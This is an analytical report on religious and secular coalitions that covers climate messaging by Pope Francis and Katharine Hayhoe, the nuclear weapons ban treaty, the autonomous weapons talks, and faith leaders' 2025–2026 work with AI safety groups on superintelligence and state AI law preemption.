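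The pope's name influenced conservative and highly religious Catholics, but no more than it influenced other Catholics, so it did not bring the two sides closer. Responses varied sharply with what people already thought of Francis as a leader. An organiser choosing a religious messenger should therefore find out how the intended audience regards that person rather than assume that high office is enough.

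In another national experiment, with 1,212 adults, brief exposure to Pope Francis made people more likely to call climate change a moral issue. The effect was particularly clear among Republicans, but only Democrats felt more personally responsible for causing climate change and for reducing it.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies asked about different things at different times. Li and colleagues finished interviewing in early July, when commentators were still arguing over whether a pope should talk about climate science. Maibach's team asked again in October, after a popular papal visit. Many Catholics became more certain that the world is warming, but a person can do that without changing their mind about what is causing it.

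Average concern can rise slightly even as liberals and conservatives move further apart. Suppose that concern rises by six points among liberals and falls by two among an equal number of conservatives. The average goes up by two points, but the groups are eight points further apart. *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change* (Landrum and Vasquez, 2020), a review of the research, found strong evidence that liberals and conservatives responded differently, and weaker, correlational evidence of small and perhaps temporary gains overall.

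Landrum and Robert Lull suggested in a 2017 commentary, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center summarised, that Francis had appealed to moral values that liberals hold more strongly than conservatives do. A different argument might have worked better, but a pope writes for the whole Church, and a coalition that recruits him cannot expect to choose his arguments.

The encyclical's record suggests that a famous religious leader helps a campaign more by encouraging people who already agree than by converting opponents. That can be useful if the supporters are numerous but inactive. It helps much less when a coalition needs Republican votes, as the climate campaigners did in 2010.

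### Lectures to evangelical students

Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian, tries to persuade other evangelicals who doubt climate science. Webb and Hayhoe (2017), in *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs*, surveyed 88 students before and after they heard her speak. One group attended a live lecture, another watched a recording, and a third watched a version without the passages that answered common misconceptions. All three groups became more accepting of climate science by similar amounts. According to Skeptical Science, 55 per cent of the students gave the issue a higher priority afterwards.

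A larger study, *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* (Doug Hayhoe, 2019), followed at evangelical institutions in New York State, Texas and Canada. It found that the most conservative students gained as much as the others from a recorded lecture, and that most of the gains were still statistically significant a month later. Removing the Christian framing made no difference, except on a question about Christian responsibility.

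These results look much more encouraging than those for the pope, but they come from an unusual setting. The students listened to a whole lecture, while most Americans learned about the encyclical from news reports, often along with criticism of it. The lecture was also given at a Christian college with a faculty member's backing. Doug Hayhoe and his colleagues think this context may matter more than the talk's religious language.

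Neither study shows how much the speaker's faith contributed, because the students never heard the same lecture from a non-believer. In the 2017 study every group heard some version of the talk, so some students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Because Doug Hayhoe is Katharine Hayhoe's father, as Physics World noted, it would help to have someone else repeat the work. Still, the finding fits Schonfeld and Winter-Levy's suggestion that people can respond to facts from a source they trust.

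### Clergy who rarely mention the subject

Most churchgoers hear from a local priest or pastor far more often than from a national leader. Few priests preached about *Laudato Si'* when it appeared. In a poll that July, cited by Li and colleagues, 40 per cent of American Catholics had heard of the encyclical, and only 23 per cent of those had heard about it at Mass. Awareness had not grown much almost nine years later, when *American Catholics' Views on Climate Justice* (Kramarek, Gaunt and colleagues, 2024) found that only a third of respondents knew of the letter, according to The Catholic Herald (2026).

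Religious leaders sometimes hold views that they don't share with their congregations. In 2025 the psychologists Stylianos Syropoulos and Gregg Sparkman reported that nearly nine in ten Christian leaders in the United States accepted that humans were contributing to climate change. About half had never discussed it with their congregation, and only about a quarter had mentioned it more than once or twice. Churchgoers greatly underestimated how many of their leaders accepted it. Telling some churchgoers the true figure made them more likely to think that other members of their church would be open to discussing the subject.

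An organiser could therefore survey a denomination's own clergy, which would be easier than recruiting a famous signatory and might show pastors that most of their colleagues agree with them. But pastors also fear conflict in their churches, so some might still stay silent. New America's *Climate Care* describes ministers who joined the evangelical climate campaign and then quietly backed away.

Statements by national leaders do not seem to have changed Christian opinion much over the longer term either. The political scientist David Konisky used Gallup surveys from 1990 to 2015 to test claims about a "greening of Christianity". Many denominations published statements on the environment in those years, but he found no sign that American Christians had become more concerned about it. If anything, their concern had declined. His data end too early to include any effect of the encyclical, and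 they cannot show what would have happened without the leaders' statements. Still, a growing number of church declarations is poor evidence of growing concern among members.

### Asking believers about AI

Surveys on AI often measure a general feeling. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned. Some may have been thinking of their jobs and others of faked videos or loss of human control, so we cannot tell from their answers which law they would support.

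Gallup asked a question closer to policy that spring, and 80 per cent of about 3,100 adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. But people who agree with that statement may still disagree about licences, bans or who should be liable for harm. A coalition needs to ask about the provision it wants and mention the main drawback.

National figures also hide differences between worldview communities, and comparing those communities takes a large sample. Atheists and agnostics made up 5.6 per cent of the people Li and colleagues interviewed. An ordinary poll of 1,000 adults would include about 56 of them, with a margin of error of around 13 percentage points. If such a poll found humanists ten points more worried about AI than Catholics, the difference could be due to chance. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting extra members of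 small groups, as Li and colleagues did with Catholics. They should also divide each group by party, since Catholic Democrats and Catholic Republicans differed far more over climate change than Catholics as a whole differed from the public.

The experiments with Francis and the Hayhoe lectures were all about climate change, and their results may not carry over to AI. By 2015 Republicans had heard their party's leaders question climate science for years. Where parties have not taken such firm positions on AI, a religious leader may meet less resistance. But Francis could point to a scientific consensus about warming. Experts disagree much more about whether AI could escape human control, so a leader who raises that danger has less settled evidence to offer.

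Researchers could study the question again using Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Catholic theology calls the way the faithful take up a teaching "reception", and *Receiving Magnifica Humanitas* (Holquin, 2026) was already applying the term to the encyclical that June.

### How to test a message first

Suppose a church leader is willing to endorse a bill requiring independent safety tests for powerful AI systems. Before building a campaign around the endorsement, the organisers could randomly divide a sample of church members into three groups. One group reads the leader's statement, another reads the same argument from a computer scientist whose religion isn't mentioned, and a control group reads about something unrelated. Comparing the first group with the control group shows whether the leader's statement persuades people, and comparing it with the second shows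 whether the religious messenger adds anything.

Everyone should then answer a question about the bill and another about how much they trust the leader. Falling trust among conservatives would be an early sign of the reaction Li and colleagues describe. The organisers should decide in advance which groups they most need to persuade, because someone who compares enough groups afterwards will usually find one whose answers shifted.

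They should also offer every participant a chance to write to a legislator and count how many do. This is better than asking people months later what they remember doing, but it takes a large sample because few people write. If 9 per cent would write anyway and the message raises this to 12 per cent, the organisers need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With only 100 in each group, they would probably miss it and might wrongly conclude that the leader had no influence.

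A second survey a month later would show whether any change in opinion had lasted. The organisers should send it without reminding people of the original message. If the vote on the bill is a year away, they should wait longer before the second survey, since an effect that fades within weeks will not help them.

When the message is a sermon, the organisers have to assign whole congregations instead of individuals, because members talk to each other. This increases the number of people they need, and the usual multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed in each church and ρ measures how much members of the same church resemble one another. With 50 people per church and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is about two, so each group needs about 3,200 people from 64 churches. Few denominations would agree to withhold a sermon from half of the churches permanently, but more might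 agree if the control churches heard it after the follow-up survey.

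## Turning a shared objection into a treaty: nuclear and autonomous weapons

Governments negotiate treaties, so a religious leader can help to produce one without changing many churchgoers' minds. The Holy See can also sign treaties itself. In September 2017 it was one of the first three parties to ratify the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, after churches, doctors and disarmament groups had campaigned for it together. The treaty binds only the countries that have joined, and none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has done so. Some of the same organisations now want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person's involvement. They have not succeeded, largely because the countries building the weapons can block an agreement in the forum where the organisations are working.

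### From three conferences to a vote

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 barred most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The five that already had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament but accepted no deadline, and by the 2000s many other governments thought the promise was empty. The UN's permanent disarmament forum could not help, because it works by consensus and had not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

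The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in Australia in 2007 and grew out of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors that had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Organisations that joined ICAN kept their own beliefs and supported a single demand, a treaty banning the weapons. By 2017 ICAN had more than 460 partners in about 100 countries, including the World Council of Churches, the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, as well as secular medical and disarmament groups.

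Three governments then held conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people. Norway hosted the first in Oslo in March 2013, Mexico the second in February 2014 and Austria the third in Vienna that December. Attendance rose from 127 states to 158. Scientists and relief agencies described burns, radiation sickness and the famine that could follow if soot from burning cities cooled the climate. The Norwegian chair concluded that no government or international body could adequately help the victims of even one detonation. In Vienna, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 states later endorsed the pledge.

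In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations. On 7 July 2017 the negotiators adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. It forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and requires them to help people under their jurisdiction who have been harmed by nuclear weapons use or testing.

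### What the churches contributed

The Holy See first had to change its own position. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that nuclear deterrence could be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. In a paper circulated at the Vienna conference in 2014, the Holy See argued that this condition had not been met, because governments were modernising their arsenals and treating deterrence as permanent. The Holy See has no vote in the General Assembly, but it had one at the treaty conference and voted in favour. In November 2017 Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons.

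The World Council of Churches has about 350 member churches, mostly Protestant and Orthodox. In 2014 its central committee called on governments to ban the weapons and encouraged member churches to press their own governments to do so. This gave the campaign contacts in countries where a disarmament group might have had none.

Dutch campaigners got their government to attend the treaty negotiations but did not change its view of what kept the country safe. PAX, a peace organisation with Catholic and Protestant roots, joined the Dutch Red Cross and a bank in collecting more than 45,000 signatures for a national ban on nuclear weapons. The petition required parliament to debate the issue, and parliament pressed the reluctant government to attend. The Netherlands was the only NATO member that took part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty, which it considered incompatible with its NATO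 obligations.

It is hard to tell how many votes the churches won elsewhere. Most countries in Latin America, Africa and the South Pacific had already renounced nuclear weapons through regional treaties and would probably have supported a ban anyway. Diplomats from Austria, Mexico and a few other countries did most of the official work.

### Why so many could agree

The campaign's description of the harm did not depend on any worldview. If hospitals cannot treat the casualties of a nuclear explosion, a doctor has a professional reason to prevent one. A Catholic can cite the same casualties to argue that nuclear weapons cannot meet the traditional conditions for a just war, since they kill civilians and soldiers alike. Both kinds of argument continued after the negotiations. At the treaty's first review conference, IPPNW's co-president Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, began by saying that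 medicine requires prevention when there is no cure (IPPNW, 2026).

The demand for a ban was also simple enough that a pacifist who rejects all war and a general who rejects only nuclear weapons could both support it. Campaigners did not first have to agree on how many warheads each country should give up, in what order, or who would verify it. The treaty leaves much of this to later negotiations with any nuclear-armed state that decides to join.

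Neither advantage would have produced a treaty under a consensus rule. The conference followed the General Assembly's procedures, which let a two-thirds majority adopt a text if negotiators could not reach consensus. All the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies stayed away, so a proposal needed the support of two-thirds of the countries that came, most of which preferred a ban to the existing law. If every nuclear-armed state had held a veto, there would almost certainly have been no text that all parties preferred to the existing law.

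### Whether the ban has changed anything

The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty. It came into force in January 2021, after the fiftieth ratification. In September 2025 it had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying.

ICAN expects the treaty to work by stigma. On this theory, a weapon that much of the world has outlawed becomes harder to defend in public and to finance, even in countries that reject the ban. Treaties against landmines and cluster munitions offer some support for this. The United States never joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but in 2016 the last American manufacturer stopped making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. In 2018 the largest Dutch pension fund announced it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear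 weapons, and referred to changing views in society.

The treaty's opponents have also acted as though it could do damage. In 2016 the United States warned its NATO allies that a ban could have wide-ranging effects on their military cooperation, and asked them to vote against negotiations. In 2020 it wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty, urging them to withdraw.

The argument that the treaty changes nothing rests mainly on what the nuclear-armed states have done since. Letman (2026) reports in *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* that spending on nuclear weapons grew by nearly 20 per cent last year. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. That May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in 16 years to agree on a final document.

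Stigma can also weaken when a government feels threatened. Sweden voted for the nuclear ban in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it and joined NATO in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia. These five had joined the treaty, so the stigma against landmines should have been strongest among governments like theirs.

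Arsenals might have grown even faster without the treaty, but nobody can measure that. The absence of nuclear war can't be credited to the treaty either, because countries stopped using nuclear weapons in war after 1945, decades before it existed. The evidence is consistent with a modest effect on investors and sympathetic governments, but there is no sign that any nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

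The parties can still do some things without those states. At their first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The countries that carried out most of the tests are outside the treaty, so it doesn't oblige them to contribute.

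### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched Stop Killer Robots in 2013. PAX was a founding member, so the coalition had religious participants from the start. Soka Gakkai International joined, and the World Council of Churches later published a campaign guide for its members. AI researchers supplied technical authority. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, organised an open letter against autonomous weapons, which thousands of them signed. The secular side of this campaign, like that of ICAN, has mainly been professional and human rights organisations rather than organised humanists.

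Popes have stated the Catholic objection in words that secular campaigners can quote. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) cites Francis's 2024 warning that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human ...". Leo XIV wrote in his May 2026 encyclical that decisions to use lethal force must remain under responsible human control. The Holy See has also asked for a moratorium on developing AI weapons, and renewed that request in February 2026, according to a news report cited in Hanson Bridgett's (2026) court brief for a group of Catholic theologians.

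The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a secular body, makes a similar argument about dignity that doesn't depend on belief in God. An ICRC expert told reporters that weapons aimed at people reduce a human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The American Catholic bishops, in USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare* (2026), trace human dignity to God, who "knit" the body together.

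A second objection concerns reliability. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that users of an autonomous weapon probably will not know exactly what it will hit. Engineers might eventually solve this problem. If a machine became better than a soldier at telling civilians from combatants, someone who cared only about errors might start to favour it, but someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill would still object.

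The treaty that the UN and the ICRC want would address the two concerns separately, banning both weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. The dignity argument would still justify the second ban even if the technology improved. A coalition that asked only for reliable weapons could lose half its members once the weapons became reliable.

### The Geneva talks in November 2026

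Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Also in 2023, the ICRC counted 164 states in favour of a General Assembly resolution on the urgency of the problem, though their support did not commit them to a ban.

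The convention's review conference opened in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed hardest for a binding agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a report in the Guardian, says they wanted governments to negotiate it within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

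The talks ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough and raised procedural objections. The parties instead told a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding.

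The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots considered it a diluted mandate. Both descriptions are fair, since governments have agreed to write a text but kept the right to make it voluntary.

| | Nuclear ban | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Two-thirds majority if consensus failed | Consensus of 128 parties |
| Result | Binding treaty in 2017 | Drafting in 2027–28, legal form undecided |
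| Governments with most to give up | Stayed away | Took part and blocked a treaty mandate |

### Supporters and the countries that must change

Most of the countries that voted for the nuclear ban had already renounced nuclear weapons, so joining meant promising not to acquire them. A ban reduces arsenals only if the countries that own the weapons also agree to it or are forced to. Religious and secular groups can resolve every difference between themselves and still not secure the agreement of those countries, because the groups' differences were never the main obstacle. The United Nations vote on cloning had a similar limit, since Britain opposed the declaration and continued its research.

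Campaigners on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus forum and negotiate with willing governments, as their predecessors did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could have a treaty within a few years, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out. Guterres and the ICRC preferred to try the convention first. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes their view that the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules. The main military powers are already parties to the convention, but keeping them involved after November means two more years of drafting and possibly a text without legal force.

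A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might achieve more than the nuclear ban has, because many countries that could build these weapons do not yet depend on them. Some of those countries might join, and the treaty would then restrain them. The longer governments wait, the more of them will have autonomous weapons in service and a reason not to join.

### The American letter of April 2026

A country that will not accept a treaty can still limit autonomous weapons through its own law. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI and other new technologies, 20 signatories asked the leaders of the congressional armed services committees on 17 April 2026 for a legal limit on American autonomous weapons. They wanted a person to examine each target that an AI system recommended, confirm that the attack complied with the rules of war and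 give explicit approval before any strike. They allowed exceptions in emergencies and for systems such as missile defence, where delay is dangerous.

This request was much more precise than the one the evangelicals and scientists had made about climate change in 2007. A Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the signatories considered the phrase ill-defined and objected that the Secretary of Defense could change the directive without asking Congress.

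The signatories had less institutional weight than the term "faith leaders" suggests. Six were rabbis and one was a Catholic monsignor. Others ran Mormon or Buddhist organisations or taught at a Catholic university, and one was the Future of Life Institute's liaison to religious groups. None signed as the head of a large denomination, and the letter did not mention a vote by any organisation. However, they could point to broad public sympathy. Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* cites a poll, released by the nonprofit a month earlier, in which 75 per cent of Americans wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. The question did not cover whether people would still want this if it slowed the military down.

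Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording that the signatories had criticised, but it would also require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it chose targets. If these rules became law, a defence secretary could not drop them unilaterally. But the draft would not require a person to approve each strike, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version was vaguer and left more to the Pentagon.

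It is doubtful that the letter caused even this much. Senator Jack Reed, who had received it, co-wrote the bill on which the Senate committee based its text. But Congress was also reacting to a public dispute from earlier in the year, when the Pentagon penalised the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Several other senators had introduced bills of their own. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, a group of national security and AI figures also wrote to Congress in June and presented their request as echoing Vice President J.D. Vance.

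A House bill introduced on 17 July by two Democrats and a Republican came closer to the signatories' request. It would allow the American military to use autonomous weapons to kill people deliberately only with "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Because oversight alone would be enough, an officer could oversee a group of weapons without approving each attack. The bill would exempt missile defence, as the signatories had suggested, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

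The signatories' warning about the directive proved accurate on 5 June, seven weeks after they wrote, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the 90-day deadline left too little time to study the risks to American troops. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put safeguards in the defence bill.

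## Faith groups and AI safety groups: what they have done together

The weapons letter of April 2026 came out of about a year of cooperation between faith groups and AI safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published it, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s liaison to religious groups signed it. Both organisations had already helped religious leaders publicise letters on AI. FLI had also enlisted some of those leaders in support of a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Most of this work has produced only joint statements. The main exception is a fight over whether Congress should override state AI laws, which the allies, along with many others, have won so far.

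### A letter to President Trump

On 21 May 2025, two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent Donald Trump an open letter about AI. Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. Moore had sat on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign. According to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, representatives of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) passed the letter to journalists. The text is on FLI's website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), with 32 names below it and a form for adding more.

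The signatories asked Trump to convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, so that ethicists and people of faith could consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". But they also wrote that the United States had to win the AI race, though not at any cost, and that they did not want AI to slow down. Their new partner, FLI, was campaigning against that race, which it regards as a main source of the danger.

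The signatories called themselves "pro-science" and named curing disease as a use of AI they wanted. This avoided a mistake of the 1995 campaign against gene patents, whose organisers supported medical research but did not say so in their text. Ted Peters, the Lutheran theologian who had accused those organisers of hostility to technology, signed this letter.

Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, was the only head of a large denomination on the list. Other signatories included a retired English vicar and someone who signed as "Christian and father". Nobody recorded a vote by any organisation.

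The letter doesn't seem to have influenced the President. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, a few weeks after other religious leaders had asked Congress to protect those laws.

### Superintelligence and the Rome statement

On 22 October 2025 FLI published a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Moore, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE). Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, also signed, but his signature does not commit the Holy See. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI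 advisor call for superintelligence ban* identified FLI as the organiser and disclosed that FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". If engineers proved they could control such a machine, Russell would have little left to object to, but Moore might still think it immoral. The campaign against autonomous weapons is divided in much the same way.

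The next day Kim and Moore were in Rome, where Christian and Jewish leaders signed a Joint Statement on AI Ethics at a meeting hosted by the American Security Foundation. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes the statement at length. The signatories wanted AI to be accurate and transparent, to protect privacy and security, and to serve human dignity and the common good. They also drew a "collective moral red line" at superintelligence, with nearly the same definition and the same conditions as FLI's. A legislator who received both texts should not treat them as independent conclusions.

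At least one person in Rome, Kristine Torjesen, signed on behalf of an organisation. She represented BioLogos, which promotes the view that Christianity and modern science are compatible. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article published the following summer, Kim (2026) gave a personal reason for joining: a "pro-human worldview" would not "emerge spontaneously".

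The group met again in Athens around the time that Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI in May 2026. Participants reaffirmed the Rome statement and launched a project called Moral Compass, according to the National Association of Evangelicals. The project will bring religious and technical communities together, train leaders, and develop ways to measure whether AI systems fit ethical and religious values. It gives the group work to do between summits, which the 1995 signatories never had. But the association mentions no law that participants wanted passed.

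### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Organisations as well as individuals endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles published in March for "keeping humans in charge" of AI. Its website displays about 40 of these organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, and several AI safety groups, such as FLI, ControlAI and Pause AI. The religious organisations are Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and Organized Intelligence, a project led by Latter-day Saints. None of these three is a church with members to consult.

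Some of the endorsers have since gone further through the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and plans to coordinate their work on state, federal and international policy. Anthony Aguirre of FLI is one of its founders, and its members include ARI and the American Security Foundation, which hosted the Rome meeting. This looks more like the start of a joint campaign than another list of names. However, the coalition still has to turn its broad aim, a future in which AI is "safe, democratized, and fair", into a bill.

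### Preemption in the summer of 2025

The fight over preemption, or overriding state laws, began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans then tied the halt to federal money for broadband, so a state that regulated AI could lose that money.

Religious leaders wrote to Congress opposing the plan. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) announced on its website that it had joined them, and objected that the broadband condition pressured states to give up their authority in exchange for essential infrastructure. In 2007, senators had argued about whether the NAE's lobbyist, Richard Cizik, spoke for the association on climate change. This time the association's position was clear because it had published it.

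On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt. The result was harder to win than the margin suggests, and it depended on a few Republicans in the last days of June. Days before the vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Ted Cruz, the halt's main Senate sponsor, had agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the halt. Once it was clear that the halt would fail, even Cruz voted to remove it.

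Many groups were urging senators to reject the halt. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress in May, and 17 Republican governors followed in June. They were defending their own states' laws, and Republican senators had to work with them at home. Child-safety groups warned that the halt would shield companies whose chatbots harmed children. Labour unions and populists such as Bannon also opposed it.

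Some religious conservatives worked directly with the populists. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, helps run a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists and religious leaders. Chow (2025) reported in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* that members of this network circulated the faith leaders' letters and held private discussions with the team behind Bannon's programme. Chris MacKenzie, ARI's head of communications, told Chow that faith leaders "have a real impact" on members of Congress whose religion guides them. He may be right, but ARI promotes the letters, and no senator has publicly attributed a vote to them.

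### The defence bill and after

Republican leaders soon tried again to block state enforcement of AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language, and opponents learned that it might go into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

On 24 November religious leaders sent congressional leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). A coalition called Word & Wisdom led the effort, and MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, counted 43 signatories. They were a more varied group than the signatories of the letter to Trump. Kim signed as president of the NAE. Other signatories included the founder of the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel, the two directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, a representative of the Buddhism & AI Initiative and nearly 20 rabbis.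 Only Napp Nazworth of the American Values Coalition had an asterisk explaining that the organisation was named for identification. The letter does not show how many of the others had their boards' approval.

The signatories argued that the people closest to a community often understand its needs best, and that preemption would shut religious communities and local lawmakers out of decisions about schools, hospitals and homes. They also wanted a strong federal law, provided it left states free to do more. They listed protections for children and workers, as well as protections against fake sexual images. They did not mention superintelligence or loss of human control.

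A group of state lawmakers sent Congress its own letter on the same day. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. Trump's executive order, signed that December, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a President cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

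In June 2026 the idea returned in a milder form. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for only three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, the leading AI companies would be audited twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

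That September, twenty organisations sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking for binding safety standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. FLI, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies all signed, but no church did. Officials from 23 states also urged Congress to regulate AI that month (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026).

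By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a preemption law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a secular group, has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### How much credit the faith leaders deserve

Opponents of preemption needed only to stop Congress from acting, which was easier than getting it to pass a bill, as opponents of human cloning had needed to do in 2001. Opponents of preemption also didn't have to agree on what a good AI law would contain. A Baptist who wanted Texas to restrict chatbots and a trade unionist who wanted California to restrict automated firing could both defend the right of states to decide.

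The alliance did have the features associated with success in studies of lobbying. Many groups were active on the issue, and supporters of preemption could not dismiss their opponents as just Democrats or people who feared technology. An evangelical leader who had supported Trump could make it easier for a Republican to vote against Trump's advisers. If religious leaders made a difference, it was probably in June 2025, when a few Republican votes mattered. By November, senators already knew that preemption had lost 99 to 1.

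Even so, the governors and attorneys general would have opposed preemption without any letters from pastors, and they had more power over senators than the pastors did. Religious leaders most likely strengthened an opposition that would probably have won without them. Their record would be more impressive if they had helped to pass a law that state officials did not already want.

### Who pays and who organises

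The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given several kinds of grant through its Religions Initiative and alongside it. The largest published grant to a body in this alliance is $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies for a project on "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). FLI's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, the Latter-day Saint project that later endorsed the declaration. Both projects also appear in FLI's *2025 Grants*.

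FLI then issued its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, inviting religious organisations to apply for a share of up to $1.5 million. Applicants could ask for $30,000 to $300,000 and had to identify moral "red lines" for AI, which they could choose themselves. FLI offered the evangelical letter to Trump as an example. Recipients could not spend the money on lobbying, as US law defines it, or on political candidates.

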